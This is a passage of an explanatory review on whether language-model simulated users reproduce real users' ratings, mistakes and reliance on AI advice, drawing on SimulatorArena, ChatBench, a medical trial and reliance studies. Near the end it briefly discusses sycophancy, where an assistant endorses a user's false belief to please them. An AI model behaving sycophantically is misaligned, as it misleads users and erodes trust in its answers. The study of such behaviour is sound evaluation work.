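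SimulatorArena provides the strongest evidence in favour of simulated users. Dou and colleagues had people talk to nine assistants, all from 2024, ranging from Microsoft's small Phi-3 models to GPT-4o. Of the 107 participants, 66 worked on mathematics problems and 75 on documents, so some did both. Participants chose their own problem or topic, and each assistant had about 50 conversations per task.

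A simulated user then took on the same problem or topic with the same assistant, and GPT-4o rated the result from 1 to 10. Dou and colleagues adjusted the human ratings for how generous each participant was, and averaged the ratings within 27 groups. Each group combined one of the nine assistants with one of three difficulty levels or document types. They then compared the order of the groups using Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

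ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between an item's position in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. If two neighbours among nine assistants swap places, ρ falls only to 0.98.

Giving the simulator a profile of the user raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. The most useful profile for tutoring described only how the student interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. For document writing, the most useful profile also covered writing style and what the user wanted from the text. Simulated students with the profile also matched the real students somewhat better on whether they reached the right answer.

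The size of this improvement depends on how the ratings are grouped:

| Simulated user | Single conversations | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, best profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents, best profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The last column matters most to someone choosing an assistant. In tutoring, the simulator ranked the nine assistants almost perfectly without a profile. Adding the profile made the ranking slightly worse, but with only nine assistants, that drop could be chance. The profile did improve the result over the 27 groups in these data, though the gain may partly reflect better agreement on which problems are hard.

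The low correlations for documents are weak evidence against the simulator, because the human ranking is unreliable. Seven of the nine assistants received average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and with about 50 conversations each, a repeat of the human study could easily put them in a different order. People rated the other two, both Phi-3 models, clearly lower. The Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.93 with the best profile. The simulator could therefore help to tell bad writing assistants from good ones, but there is little evidence that it could choose between the good ones.

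The profiles are also a problem, because each one came from the conversation that the simulator then had to re-enact. Suppose a tutor explains a step badly and the student becomes confused and annoyed. The profile may describe someone who struggles with the concept and expresses frustration. A simulated student with this profile will probably have another bad session with the same tutor, and the two ratings will agree partly because the profile reflects the tutor's performance.

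In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the User-Sim Index, tested a related danger. They deliberately wrote users' dissatisfaction with the original assistant into the profiles as a lasting trait, then paired the simulated users with newly assigned assistants. Agreement with a ranking based on real users fell by 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, so such traces can distort a ranking, though the effect in this test was modest. In SimulatorArena, such traces would tend to raise agreement, because the simulated user met the same assistant again.

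A control condition in SimulatorArena suggests that the detailed profile may not be needed for documents. Telling the simulator only the range of the real user's message lengths raised the correlation over 27 groups to 0.71, as much as the full profile did. Like the full profile, this range came from the conversation being re-enacted, but it is much less likely to reveal how well the assistant performed. In tutoring, the length range gave a correlation of 0.66, so most of the gain came from other parts of the profile. Dou and colleagues also picked the best profile for each task using the same data on which they report its correlation, so both figures are probably a little too high.

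### Agreement on averages and on individuals

The table also shows that simulated and real ratings agree poorly on single conversations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found the same in a larger study of personal preferences. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of Llama and rank them without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, one received a description of the user, and two were trained further on people's preferences. GPT-4o then simulated each participant from their demographics and what they had written about their values and the AI behaviour they wanted.

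When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the four versions in the same order as people did, and the versions' estimated strengths correlated at 0.98 with the human estimates. When it instead read the participants' real conversations before ranking the versions, the correlation was 0.99, but the top two versions, which people also barely distinguished, swapped places.

Individual predictions were much weaker. Kirk and colleagues measured them with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o averaged 0.11 when it held its own conversations and 0.22 when it read the real ones, which means it ordered about 56 and 61 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants' own rankings agreed with their separate scores on a 100-point scale for about 79 per cent of pairs (τ = 0.57).

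Averaging over hundreds of people removes much of the error in individual predictions, provided the errors do not all favour the same assistant. The average cannot show which assistant suits a particular person. Ranking four versions of one model by overall score is also an easy test, since there are only six pairs to put in the right order.

### How both studies can be right

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* and SimulatorArena measured different things, so both can be right even though they seem to disagree about whether simulated users can replace real ones. The first compared success rates for a single assistant, which tests whether simulated users give the same scores as real users. The second compared adjusted ratings across nine assistants, which tests whether simulated users rank the assistants in the same order, regardless of how high the scores are. If simulated users raised every assistant's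 score by 15 points, the ranking would stay the same even though every score was too high.

SimulatorArena's results suggest that simulated and real students succeed at different rates with the same assistant. Real students who worked with GPT-4 Turbo reached the right answer 65 per cent of the time, while simulated students in the later benchmark of 18 assistants did so 84 per cent of the time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 66 per cent for real students and 76 per cent for simulated ones. With Phi-3 Medium, simulated students did worse than real ones, at 51 per cent compared with 79 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the problems were similar in difficulty but not identical, and Phi-3 Medium had only 33 usable human conversations. Still, they suggest that the error varies between assistants.

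The ranking of assistants is reliable only if simulated users raise all their scores by a similar amount. They may not, because a simulated user who volunteers every fact removes the advantage of an assistant that asks good questions, and a lenient one removes the advantage of an assistant that does the work properly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a simulated user who asked for a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One assistant produced image files for the logo and banner, while another supplied only text prompts for creating them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

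*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* gives good reason not to use a τ-bench score to predict success with real customers, but no reason to reject a ranking based on the same simulator. SimulatorArena supports using simulated students to tell clearly better tutors from clearly worse ones, at least among assistants like the nine it tested. It does not support choosing between two assistants whose simulated ratings differ by a tenth of a point, or predicting how many students will reach the right answer.

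### Stronger simulators in 2026

Simulated users still give higher scores than real users when newer models are used. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench with GPT-5.5 as the assistant and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash as the customer. The assistant succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of conversations, compared with the 63.6 per cent they report for real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports exactly the same rate for real users, but with the older GPT-5.2 as the assistant. If the human figure comes from that study, some of the roughly 20-point difference reflects a better assistant rather than easier customers.

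In the same experiment, simulators trained to behave like users came within 10.3 points of the human figure, while every off-the-shelf model was off by at least 14.9. If the human figure is out of date, the true rate with GPT-5.5 could be higher, and the off-the-shelf models could be more accurate than they appear. A new human study with GPT-5.5 would show whether it is.

The choice of simulator also affects scores substantially among recent models. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant on 375 business tasks and changed only the simulated user. The average score moved by 15.2 points, more than many published differences between assistants. Two developers using different simulators could therefore report very different scores for the same assistant on the same tasks.

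Changing the simulator can reverse the ranking of AI systems. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user gives a coding assistant its requirements over a long session. When Claude Opus 4.7 simulated the user, GPT-5.5 solved 25.3 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7 per cent. When GPT-5.5 simulated the user, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 24.0 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash came third both times. The percentages are consistent with a set of 75 tasks, so GPT-5.5's lead may have been only two tasks, and chance could explain part of the reversal. No real users took part, so we can't tell which ranking is right.

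*EIBench* (2026), which tests how well assistants handle emotional situations, had human annotators talk to two anonymous models at a time and choose the better one. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from one simulator, Qwen3-Max, and 0.70 with the ranking from another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, excluding each simulator's own model. The two simulators agreed more closely with each other, at 0.93. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence that people would agree, since models can share the same mistakes.

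Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an AI system to make things such as web apps, games and designs. They used each simulator to rank nine assistants, then compared the results with a ranking based on about 1,000 other real sessions per assistant. SimulatorArena's method, with GPT-5-mini as the user, agreed best with this ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. Claude Sonnet 5, with a detailed profile of each user, achieved 0.44. If there were no ties, the two simulators ordered 30 and 26 of the 36 pairs of assistants correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

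Claude Sonnet 5 nevertheless matched real users' overall patterns of behaviour most closely, scoring 87 out of 100 against 79 for SimulatorArena's method. MIMESIS-9B, the larger of the two simulators that Phan and colleagues trained to be realistic, scored 82 on behaviour but came last on ranking. It received only a goal and the assistant's text, so it may have missed faults in the files the assistants produced.

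This comparison measures real users' opinions less directly than SimulatorArena does, because the users did not rate the assistants. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each reaction in their messages, for example as acceptance, correction or rejection, and labelled the simulated users' messages in the same way. If it mislabels polite dissatisfaction as acceptance in both sets of messages, the two rankings will agree more than the users' real opinions would justify.

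## Do simulated users make the mistakes that real users make?

Simulated users make far fewer communication mistakes, such as leaving out a fact or misreading a reply, than real users do. Instructing them to make mistakes tends to produce too many, or the wrong ones. The most direct evidence comes from ChatBench and the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, because both gave real and simulated users the same tasks and assistants.

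### How people get wrong what the AI gets right

ChatBench contains 7,336 conversations. To see how a person's involvement introduces errors, Chang and colleagues took the questions that an assistant answered correctly by itself in all fifty attempts. They looked at the conversations in which someone using that assistant still submitted a wrong answer, and found more than 300 with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama 3.1 8B.

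| What the assistant told the user | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

In most of these conversations, the user never received the correct answer, often because of how they worded the question. In 69 per cent of the GPT-4o cases and 58 per cent of the Llama cases, the user's first real message was not a close copy of the exam question. For instance, one exam question lists four numbers and asks which could not round to 500. Someone who types only "what rounds to 500?" will get a true reply that does not answer the exam question.

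In the remaining conversations, the assistant gave the correct answer but the user submitted a different one. These users may have trusted their own answer more, or not made much effort.

Rewording a question can also help. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a user correctly answered a question that the assistant got right less than 10 per cent of the time by itself. The assistant had given the correct answer in 49 per cent of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43 per cent with Llama. In some of the others, the user spotted and corrected the assistant's mistake, which happened more often with Llama.

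These opposite effects help explain why GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank once people were involved. People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57 per cent of questions and better on 15 per cent. People using Llama did worse than that model alone on 39 per cent and better on 44 per cent. GPT-4o was right more often on its own, so there were more correct answers that users' bad questions could turn into wrong ones, while Llama made more errors for users to catch.

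A simulator therefore has to make mistakes on the same questions as real users, as well as the same number of mistakes. Testing the AI alone is a poor way to predict which questions users get wrong. Across questions, the AI's accuracy alone had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of the people using it. If people had matched the AI's accuracy on every question, the correlation would have been about 0.9 rather than 1, because there were few human answers per question.

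### A simulator trained on real conversations

Chang and colleagues built their simulator from GPT-4o. They gave it the exam question and told it to act as a person using an AI system. The simulator writes an opening message, and after each reply from the assistant, it either submits a letter as its answer or writes another message.

They then fine-tuned this simulator on the real conversations, using the same two steps. If a participant sent two messages and chose C, the conversation yields three training examples. The model is trained to write the participant's opening message in the first, to write the next message given the conversation so far in the second, and to answer C given the whole conversation in the third. The final example uses the participant's choice even when it was wrong, so the model can learn both how people ask and how they misjudge the replies.

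The researchers randomly assigned 60 per cent of the questions (237) to training and kept 40 per cent (159) for testing. On each test question, the simulator held ten new conversations with each assistant. Chang and colleagues then compared its accuracy with that of real users, on questions with at least five human answers:

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
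|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, replying freely | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| IQA-EVAL, an earlier prompted simulator | 0.50 | 0.43 | 18 points | 22 points |
| Two-step simulator, not fine-tuned | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Two-step simulator, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Without fine-tuning, adding a simulated user made the correlation worse than testing the AI with no user. The simulator greatly overestimated how well people would do, and it had perfect accuracy on far more questions than people did. A developer who used it would have spent more on computing and gotten a less accurate picture of which questions people struggle with.

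Fine-tuning clearly helped, but its advantage over the simplest method, using the AI-alone score, depends on the assistant. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.49 for the AI-alone score. For Llama, it was 0.65 compared with 0.61, and with only 124 test questions, a difference that small could easily be chance. Chang and colleagues also predicted the team's accuracy from a simple formula combining the human-alone and AI-alone scores. Its correlation was 0.55 when people had tried the question first and 0.63 when they had not. These figures may be too high, because the paper reports no test of the formula on held-out questions. Still, they suggest that much of what the fine-tuned simulator learned could be which questions people find hard.

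Splitting the data by question shows that the simulator can handle new questions of a familiar kind. The test questions came from the same five MMLU subject sets as the training questions, and the simulator had trained on conversations with both assistants. Since each participant discussed nine questions with the chatbot, almost all of them would have had conversations in both the training and test sets. So the experiment did not test whether the simulator works for a new task, a new assistant or new people. Developers mostly want to test new assistants, and a first check would be to train only on the GPT-4o conversations and predict how well people do with Llama.

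### The medical trial

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, participants worked through medical scenarios as if they were the patient. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right next step for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what was worth mentioning.

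After the human experiment, Bean and colleagues repeated it with simulated patients and the same three assistants:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the AI | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the AI | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group, who had no assigned chatbot, chose the right next step about as often as the people who used a language model, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the language model users.

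The real participants lost information at two points. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with 94.9 per cent when they were given the whole scenario, which suggests that users had not passed on everything the assistant needed. When the assistants did mention a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. Choosing was hard because the assistants suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 per cent of them were correct. The conditions that participants listed were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7 per cent.

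Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with gallstones never told the assistant where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others with symptoms of bleeding around the brain both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o sent that participant to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but it also shows how much can depend on a single detail that a patient might not think to mention.

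GPT-4o played every simulated patient. Its instructions were to have no medical knowledge, use plain language, keep messages fairly short and not invent symptoms. It held ten conversations with each assistant for each scenario, 300 in total.

The simulated patients chose the next step about as well as the AI alone, so they reproduced none of the loss in accuracy seen with real people. They lost some accuracy in naming conditions, but much less than people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or none did.

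The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. On scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher for the next step, people scored only 3.3 points higher with GPT-4o, 3.1 with Llama 3 and 2.0 with Command R+, when a perfect match would have been 10. For naming conditions, the relationship was absent or slightly negative (−0.1, −1.7 and −0.1 points). These estimates have wide margins of error because each is based on only ten scenarios.

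The trial tested one simulator with one prompt, and all of its models date from 2024. A better prompt might have simulated users more accurately. The participants were also not really ill. Real patients can answer questions about their pain without remembering a written description, so they might leave out less, although they might also be more frightened or distracted. ChatBench has a similar limitation, because participants could not copy and paste the question.

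### Why a simulated user makes so few mistakes

A person using an assistant has to remember the relevant facts, judge which ones matter, type them, read the reply and decide whether to believe it. People can make mistakes at every step. They omit facts, misstate them, misread the reply, ignore it or accept wrong advice. A simulated user has the full task description in its input each time it writes a message, so it doesn't have to remember the facts, and typing a long message takes it no effort. Its training as an assistant also encourages complete and cooperative replies.

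A simulated user can sound unsure and still be well informed. In the customer-service conversations that Zhou and colleagues studied, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of its messages, twice as often as people did, but still gave the assistant the information it needed.

Benchmark designers often remove the mistakes that remain. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark in which assistants look up information in patient records, reruns a conversation when the simulated user departs from its instructions. The most common reason for a rerun was that the user had left out a required detail (41.8 per cent), while another 19.5 per cent happened because the user ended the conversation too early. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests assistants that operate apps, reports that only 4 of 312 replies from its GPT-5.5 user were incorrect and treats this as a sign of reliability.

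The designers have a good reason for this. If the simulated user never mentions that a search should cover only last year's records, no assistant can return the right result, so the failure isn't evidence about the assistant. But users can repair many omissions. When a user leaves out the date but gives it when asked, the test can distinguish assistants that ask from assistants that guess. It is reasonable to rerun a conversation if the user never supplied a missing detail, even when asked, but a benchmark that also prevents temporary omissions will be too easy on assistants that guess.

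Researchers disagree about how often users are to blame for failures. In *Lost in Simulation*, users were the main source of failure in 62.2 per cent of failed conversations with people, while assistants were responsible for 48.9 per cent of failures with simulated users. Kantharuban and Mueller attribute only 21 per cent of failures with real people to the user, and a larger share of failures with simulators. The studies used different tasks and different methods of assigning blame, which is partly a matter of judgment. If a customer forgets to mention a second order and the assistant never asks, either could be at fault. The percentages are more useful for comparing real and simulated users within a study than for comparing studies.

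### Does telling a simulator to make mistakes help?

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, give the most detailed evidence on this. They first measured how often mistakes occur without any special instruction. They took 25 long conversations that people had held with chatbots and had GPT-4.1 take over as the user for the next 30 turns, counting the user's and the chatbot's turns together. Another model, o4-mini, then counted ten kinds of inconsistent or uncooperative behaviour in the user's messages, including these:

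| Average number per conversation | Real users | GPT-4.1 as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the other side | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Contradicting oneself | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Stating something false | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Being unclear about what one wants | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Refusing to accept a settled point | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Repeating oneself or others | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Adding needless detail | 0.12 | 0.76 |

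They also tested instructions in a different setting, where the model continued a meeting or debate and wrote every speaker's part. The prompt listed the ten behaviours and asked the model to include them as often as they had occurred earlier in the conversation. On a scale from 1 to 10 for consistency, the human conversations scored 5.2. When GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time, it scored 8.2 without the list and 1.3 with it, going from too few mistakes to far too many. When it wrote all 30 turns at once, it scored 9.3 even with the list. The instruction's effect therefore depended on how many turns the model wrote at once, which has nothing to do with how people behave.

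GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 with the list, so its total amount of inconsistency was close to the human level. But it still made mistakes that people would not make. In one simulated academic meeting, colleagues kept misunderstanding a professor on the same point after each correction.

A GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on human conversations had a similar problem. It scored 5.3, almost the same as people, but it repeated things 3.76 times per 30 turns, compared with 0.71 for people, and misunderstood others less often (0.16 compared with 0.27). The misunderstanding counts are shaky because the five human annotators hardly agreed on what counted as a misunderstanding. The difference in repetition is larger, and the annotators agreed more on what counted as repetition.

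A teaching experiment shows what can go wrong when a simulator has to keep up one particular mistake. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told seven language models to play a student who had given a wrong answer. Suppose the student adds 1/2 and 1/4 by adding the tops and the bottoms separately. A teacher might explain that fractions need a common denominator, which addresses the mistake, or talk about multiplication, which does not, or only say that the answer is wrong. Do and colleagues measured how often each kind of feedback led to the correct answer and combined the rates into a score:

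selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T is the rate after feedback that addresses the mistake, F_M the rate after feedback on a different mistake, and F_G the rate after being told only that the answer is wrong. A student who changes their answer only after feedback that addresses the mistake would score 1. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B had rates of 91, 89 and 73 per cent respectively, for a score of 0.10. Asking it to consider whether the feedback applied to its reasoning raised the score only to 0.14. The model abandoned the mistake after almost any hint that it was wrong, probably because it could solve the problem itself.

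Fine-tuning raised the score by as much as 0.56, but the training examples were ideal responses written by GPT-4o-mini, not answers from real students. Real students may also give in to a teacher whose explanation doesn't address their misconception, so a perfect score is not necessarily realistic. The task was also hard because the simulators' prompt contained the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) generated examples of faulty reasoning that linked specific misconceptions to the wrong answers they produce. Training a model on these examples made it better at giving the wrong answer that a particular misconception leads to.

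In customer service, Kantharuban and Mueller found that a simulator can make more mistakes without better predicting where failures occur. With real customers, the assistant succeeded in 61 per cent of tasks, and the customer caused 21 per cent of the failures. With a plain GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, those figures were 70 and 29 per cent. With RealUserSim, a method meant to make the simulator more like a real user, success fell to between 50 and 56 per cent, and the customer caused 59 to 65 per cent of the failures, about three times the share with real customers. A developer reading those transcripts would spend most of the time on problems that real customers rarely cause.

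Some prompts tell simulated users to make mistakes that are easy to see but may matter little. One prompt in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tells the simulated user to misspell roughly one word in five and never correct it. Most simulators do not make such errors. In *TRACER* (2026), the absence of typing errors, filler words and unfinished sentences was among the main reasons people gave for recognising a simulated customer. But current assistants can usually read a misspelled word, and adding typing errors made no clear difference to the results in ImpactBench. *TRACER* also notes that simulators do not hold back information the way real customers do, and this weakness probably matters more than the missing typing errors.

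Controlling what the simulator leaves out is more promising. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) instructs simulated patients to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, how long it has lasted, when it began, and what makes it better or worse. Participants in the Oxford trial left out some of the same details, such as the place of the gallstone pain and the sudden start of the headache. Clinicians found the vaguer patients more realistic than the original ones.

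*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator of health conversations that randomly sets whether a member of the public reveals little, some or all of the relevant information in the first message. The probabilities are based on 10,965 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. This should make incomplete first messages about as common as they are in reality, but the simulator may still leave out different facts than people do. For example, a patient who doesn't mention an old allergy and one who doesn't mention chest pain both give partial information, but only the second omission is likely to hide an emergency.

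## Do simulated users over-rely on AI advice as people do?

No published experiment seems to have found a simulated user that relies on AI advice the way people do. In the closest comparison, some language models almost never relied on an AI system's answer, and another relied on it nearly every time. Newer models object to wrong statements much more often than real users do, so a test that used them would probably underestimate how much people over-rely on AI.

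### Measuring reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior and trust as a state of mind. Someone who is short of time may follow advice without trusting it, so researchers look at people's decisions as well as asking how they feel about the system.

A common experiment has three steps. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did this with 400 people and two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The advice came from GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for about half of it to be wrong. They counted only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, since someone who already agrees has no decision to make. These are the results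 for participants who saw plain advice, scaled to 100 decisions of each kind:

| | Switched to the advice | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was right | 66 | 34 |
| The advice was wrong | 56 | 44 |

People accepted 56 per cent of wrong advice, which measures overreliance, and rejected 34 per cent of right advice, which measures underreliance. They were therefore only slightly more likely to accept right advice (66 per cent) than wrong advice, a ratio of about 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that they could not tell the two apart. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, which covers both overreliance and underreliance.

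Bo, Wan and Anderson also gave other participants one of three versions of the advice meant to improve reliance:

| Version of the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 44% | 29% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 1.35 |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% | 1.54 |

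All three versions reduced overreliance. Highlighting and implied answers may also have led people to reject correct advice more often, though those increases could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and it did not do so in a second task, where participants estimated the number of beans in a jar.

Other recent studies show who over-relies and how. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's replies and recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people as they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. People who over-relied more tended to skip the task description and copy whole passages. Some doubted a planted error, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it anyway. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants with more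 trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. A realistic group of simulated users would need both trusting and sceptical members, with the trusting ones wrong more often when the assistant is wrong.

### Rely on the answer or look it up

The most detailed test of simulated reliance repeats a human experiment from *Rel-A.I.*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024). In the original experiment, participants played a trivia game with AI agents. They saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. Relying on a right answer earned points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero. The points did not affect participants' pay.

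In one version, 50 people faced 90 questions, 18 each on college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. Each agent had a label naming its subject and opened with words expressing strong, moderate or weak certainty. This gives a reliance rate for each of the 15 combinations of subject and certainty. The rates measure how willing people are to rely on an agent, which is not quite the same as overreliance, because people never see the answer and so cannot accept one that looks wrong.

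Wang and Hu (October 2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same 90 questions to language models. Four small models went through the questions 48 times, replying to each with one of two words, for relying or looking up. In a separate test of four models, including three larger ones, Wang and Hu labelled the options A and B and calculated how likely each model was to pick each letter, averaging the results over both orders of the options.

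The table gives the reliance rates averaged over the five subjects. The last two columns compare each model with people across all 15 rates:

| | Strong certainty | Moderate | Weak | Average error in rates | Average error in subject effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% | | |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 13% | 0% | 42.6 | 12.0 |
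| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% | 38.3 | 12.4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% | 37.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (A or B) | 32% | 12% | 0% | 35.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (A or B) | 35% | 22% | 0% | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small (A or B) | 43% | 33% | 11% | 22.5 | 8.3 |

The smallest Qwen model always looked the answer up. Phi-3.5 mini usually relied on the agent, even when the agent's reply expressed uncertainty. Among the models that chose between A and B, Mistral Small came closest to people's reliance rates, but was off by 22.5 points on average.

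A subject effect is the difference in reliance between two academic subjects at the same level of certainty. People relied on a confident agent 6.8 points more often for college mathematics than for law. The difference was 9.8 points for Mistral Small and 53.4 for Qwen2.5 72B. Five subjects make ten pairs, so three levels of certainty give 30 subject effects. Mistral Small's error across these effects averaged 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that the subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that two human studies of this size would differ by 3.5 points.

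A researcher would therefore have done better to ignore the subject than to use any of the models whose answers varied. The smallest Qwen model also scores 4.6, because it never relies on anyone and so shows no differences between subjects. A simulator can thus have a low error in effects even if its answers don't change with the conditions.

The models responded to certainty in the same direction as people. Across the 15 combinations, Qwen2.5 72B had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people. But people relied 77 points more often after a strongly certain opening than after a weak one, while for Mistral Small the difference was 32 points. A designer using Mistral Small could learn that hedged wording reduces people's reliance, but would greatly underestimate by how much.

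Wang and Hu wrote eight personas that varied the player's familiarity with trivia, habit of checking answers and use of chatbots. With these personas, Phi-3.5 mini's error in rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, below Mistral Small's, but its error in subject effects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. Swapping options A and B also moved the rates by 4 to 8 points on average, about as much as, or more than, a typical subject effect in the human data.

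Wang and Hu also paired every question with all five agents to find out whether the models were reacting to the question or to the agent's label. When the agent sounded certain, Mistral Small relied on it 13.3 points more often if the agent's subject matched the question. People might reasonably do the same, but the original study always matched the two, so there is no human figure for comparison.

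These results come from open models released in 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 might do better. The human data are 15 averages, without the individual choices behind them. The 3.5-point estimate assumes that all choices were independent, although each person made 90 of them. Only eight of the 30 human subject effects are clearly distinguishable from chance. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had not published which question went with which level of certainty, so Wang and Hu had to pair them again. These limitations make the errors in subject effects uncertain, but they cannot explain why Phi-3.5 mini relied on unsure agents 77 per cent of the time and people only 9 per cent.

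### When the assistant is wrong

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, a November 2026 study by Xindi Huang of the University of Sydney, suggests that simulated users accept wrong answers less readily than real users do. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that simulated customers on τ-bench are more cooperative than real ones. Huang's main comparison covers about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed something the user believed, with GPT-6 Luna as the simulated user. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled each real or simulated reply as pushback if it doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

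Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. For GPT-6 Luna, both figures were 27.1 per cent. Huang then had a language model judge whether the assistant's position was correct, which reveals what the simulated users were reacting to:

| The assistant | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user and is right | 19% | 21% |
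| Challenges the user and is wrong | 24% | 49% |
| Endorses the user's belief and is right | 7% | 16% |
| Endorses the user's belief and is wrong | 12% | 58% |

Real users reacted mainly to whether the assistant agreed with them, but GPT-6 Luna, when simulating them, reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing can ever fall into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim. The simulated user pointed out the flaw in it, correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. GPT-6 Luna did something similar in 10 of 20 such conversations that a language model checked, and no real user did.

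This matters most when testing for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When an assistant endorses a false belief, most real users are pleased and carry on. A simulated user that objects more than half the time gives the assistant far more chances to correct itself than real users would.

Other models have the same problem as GPT-6 Luna. When GPT-6.1 Sol played the user, it objected to 62 per cent of wrong challenges and 26 per cent of right ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but they also objected more when the assistant was wrong than when it was right, and they objected much more than people overall. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, objected slightly less than people did.

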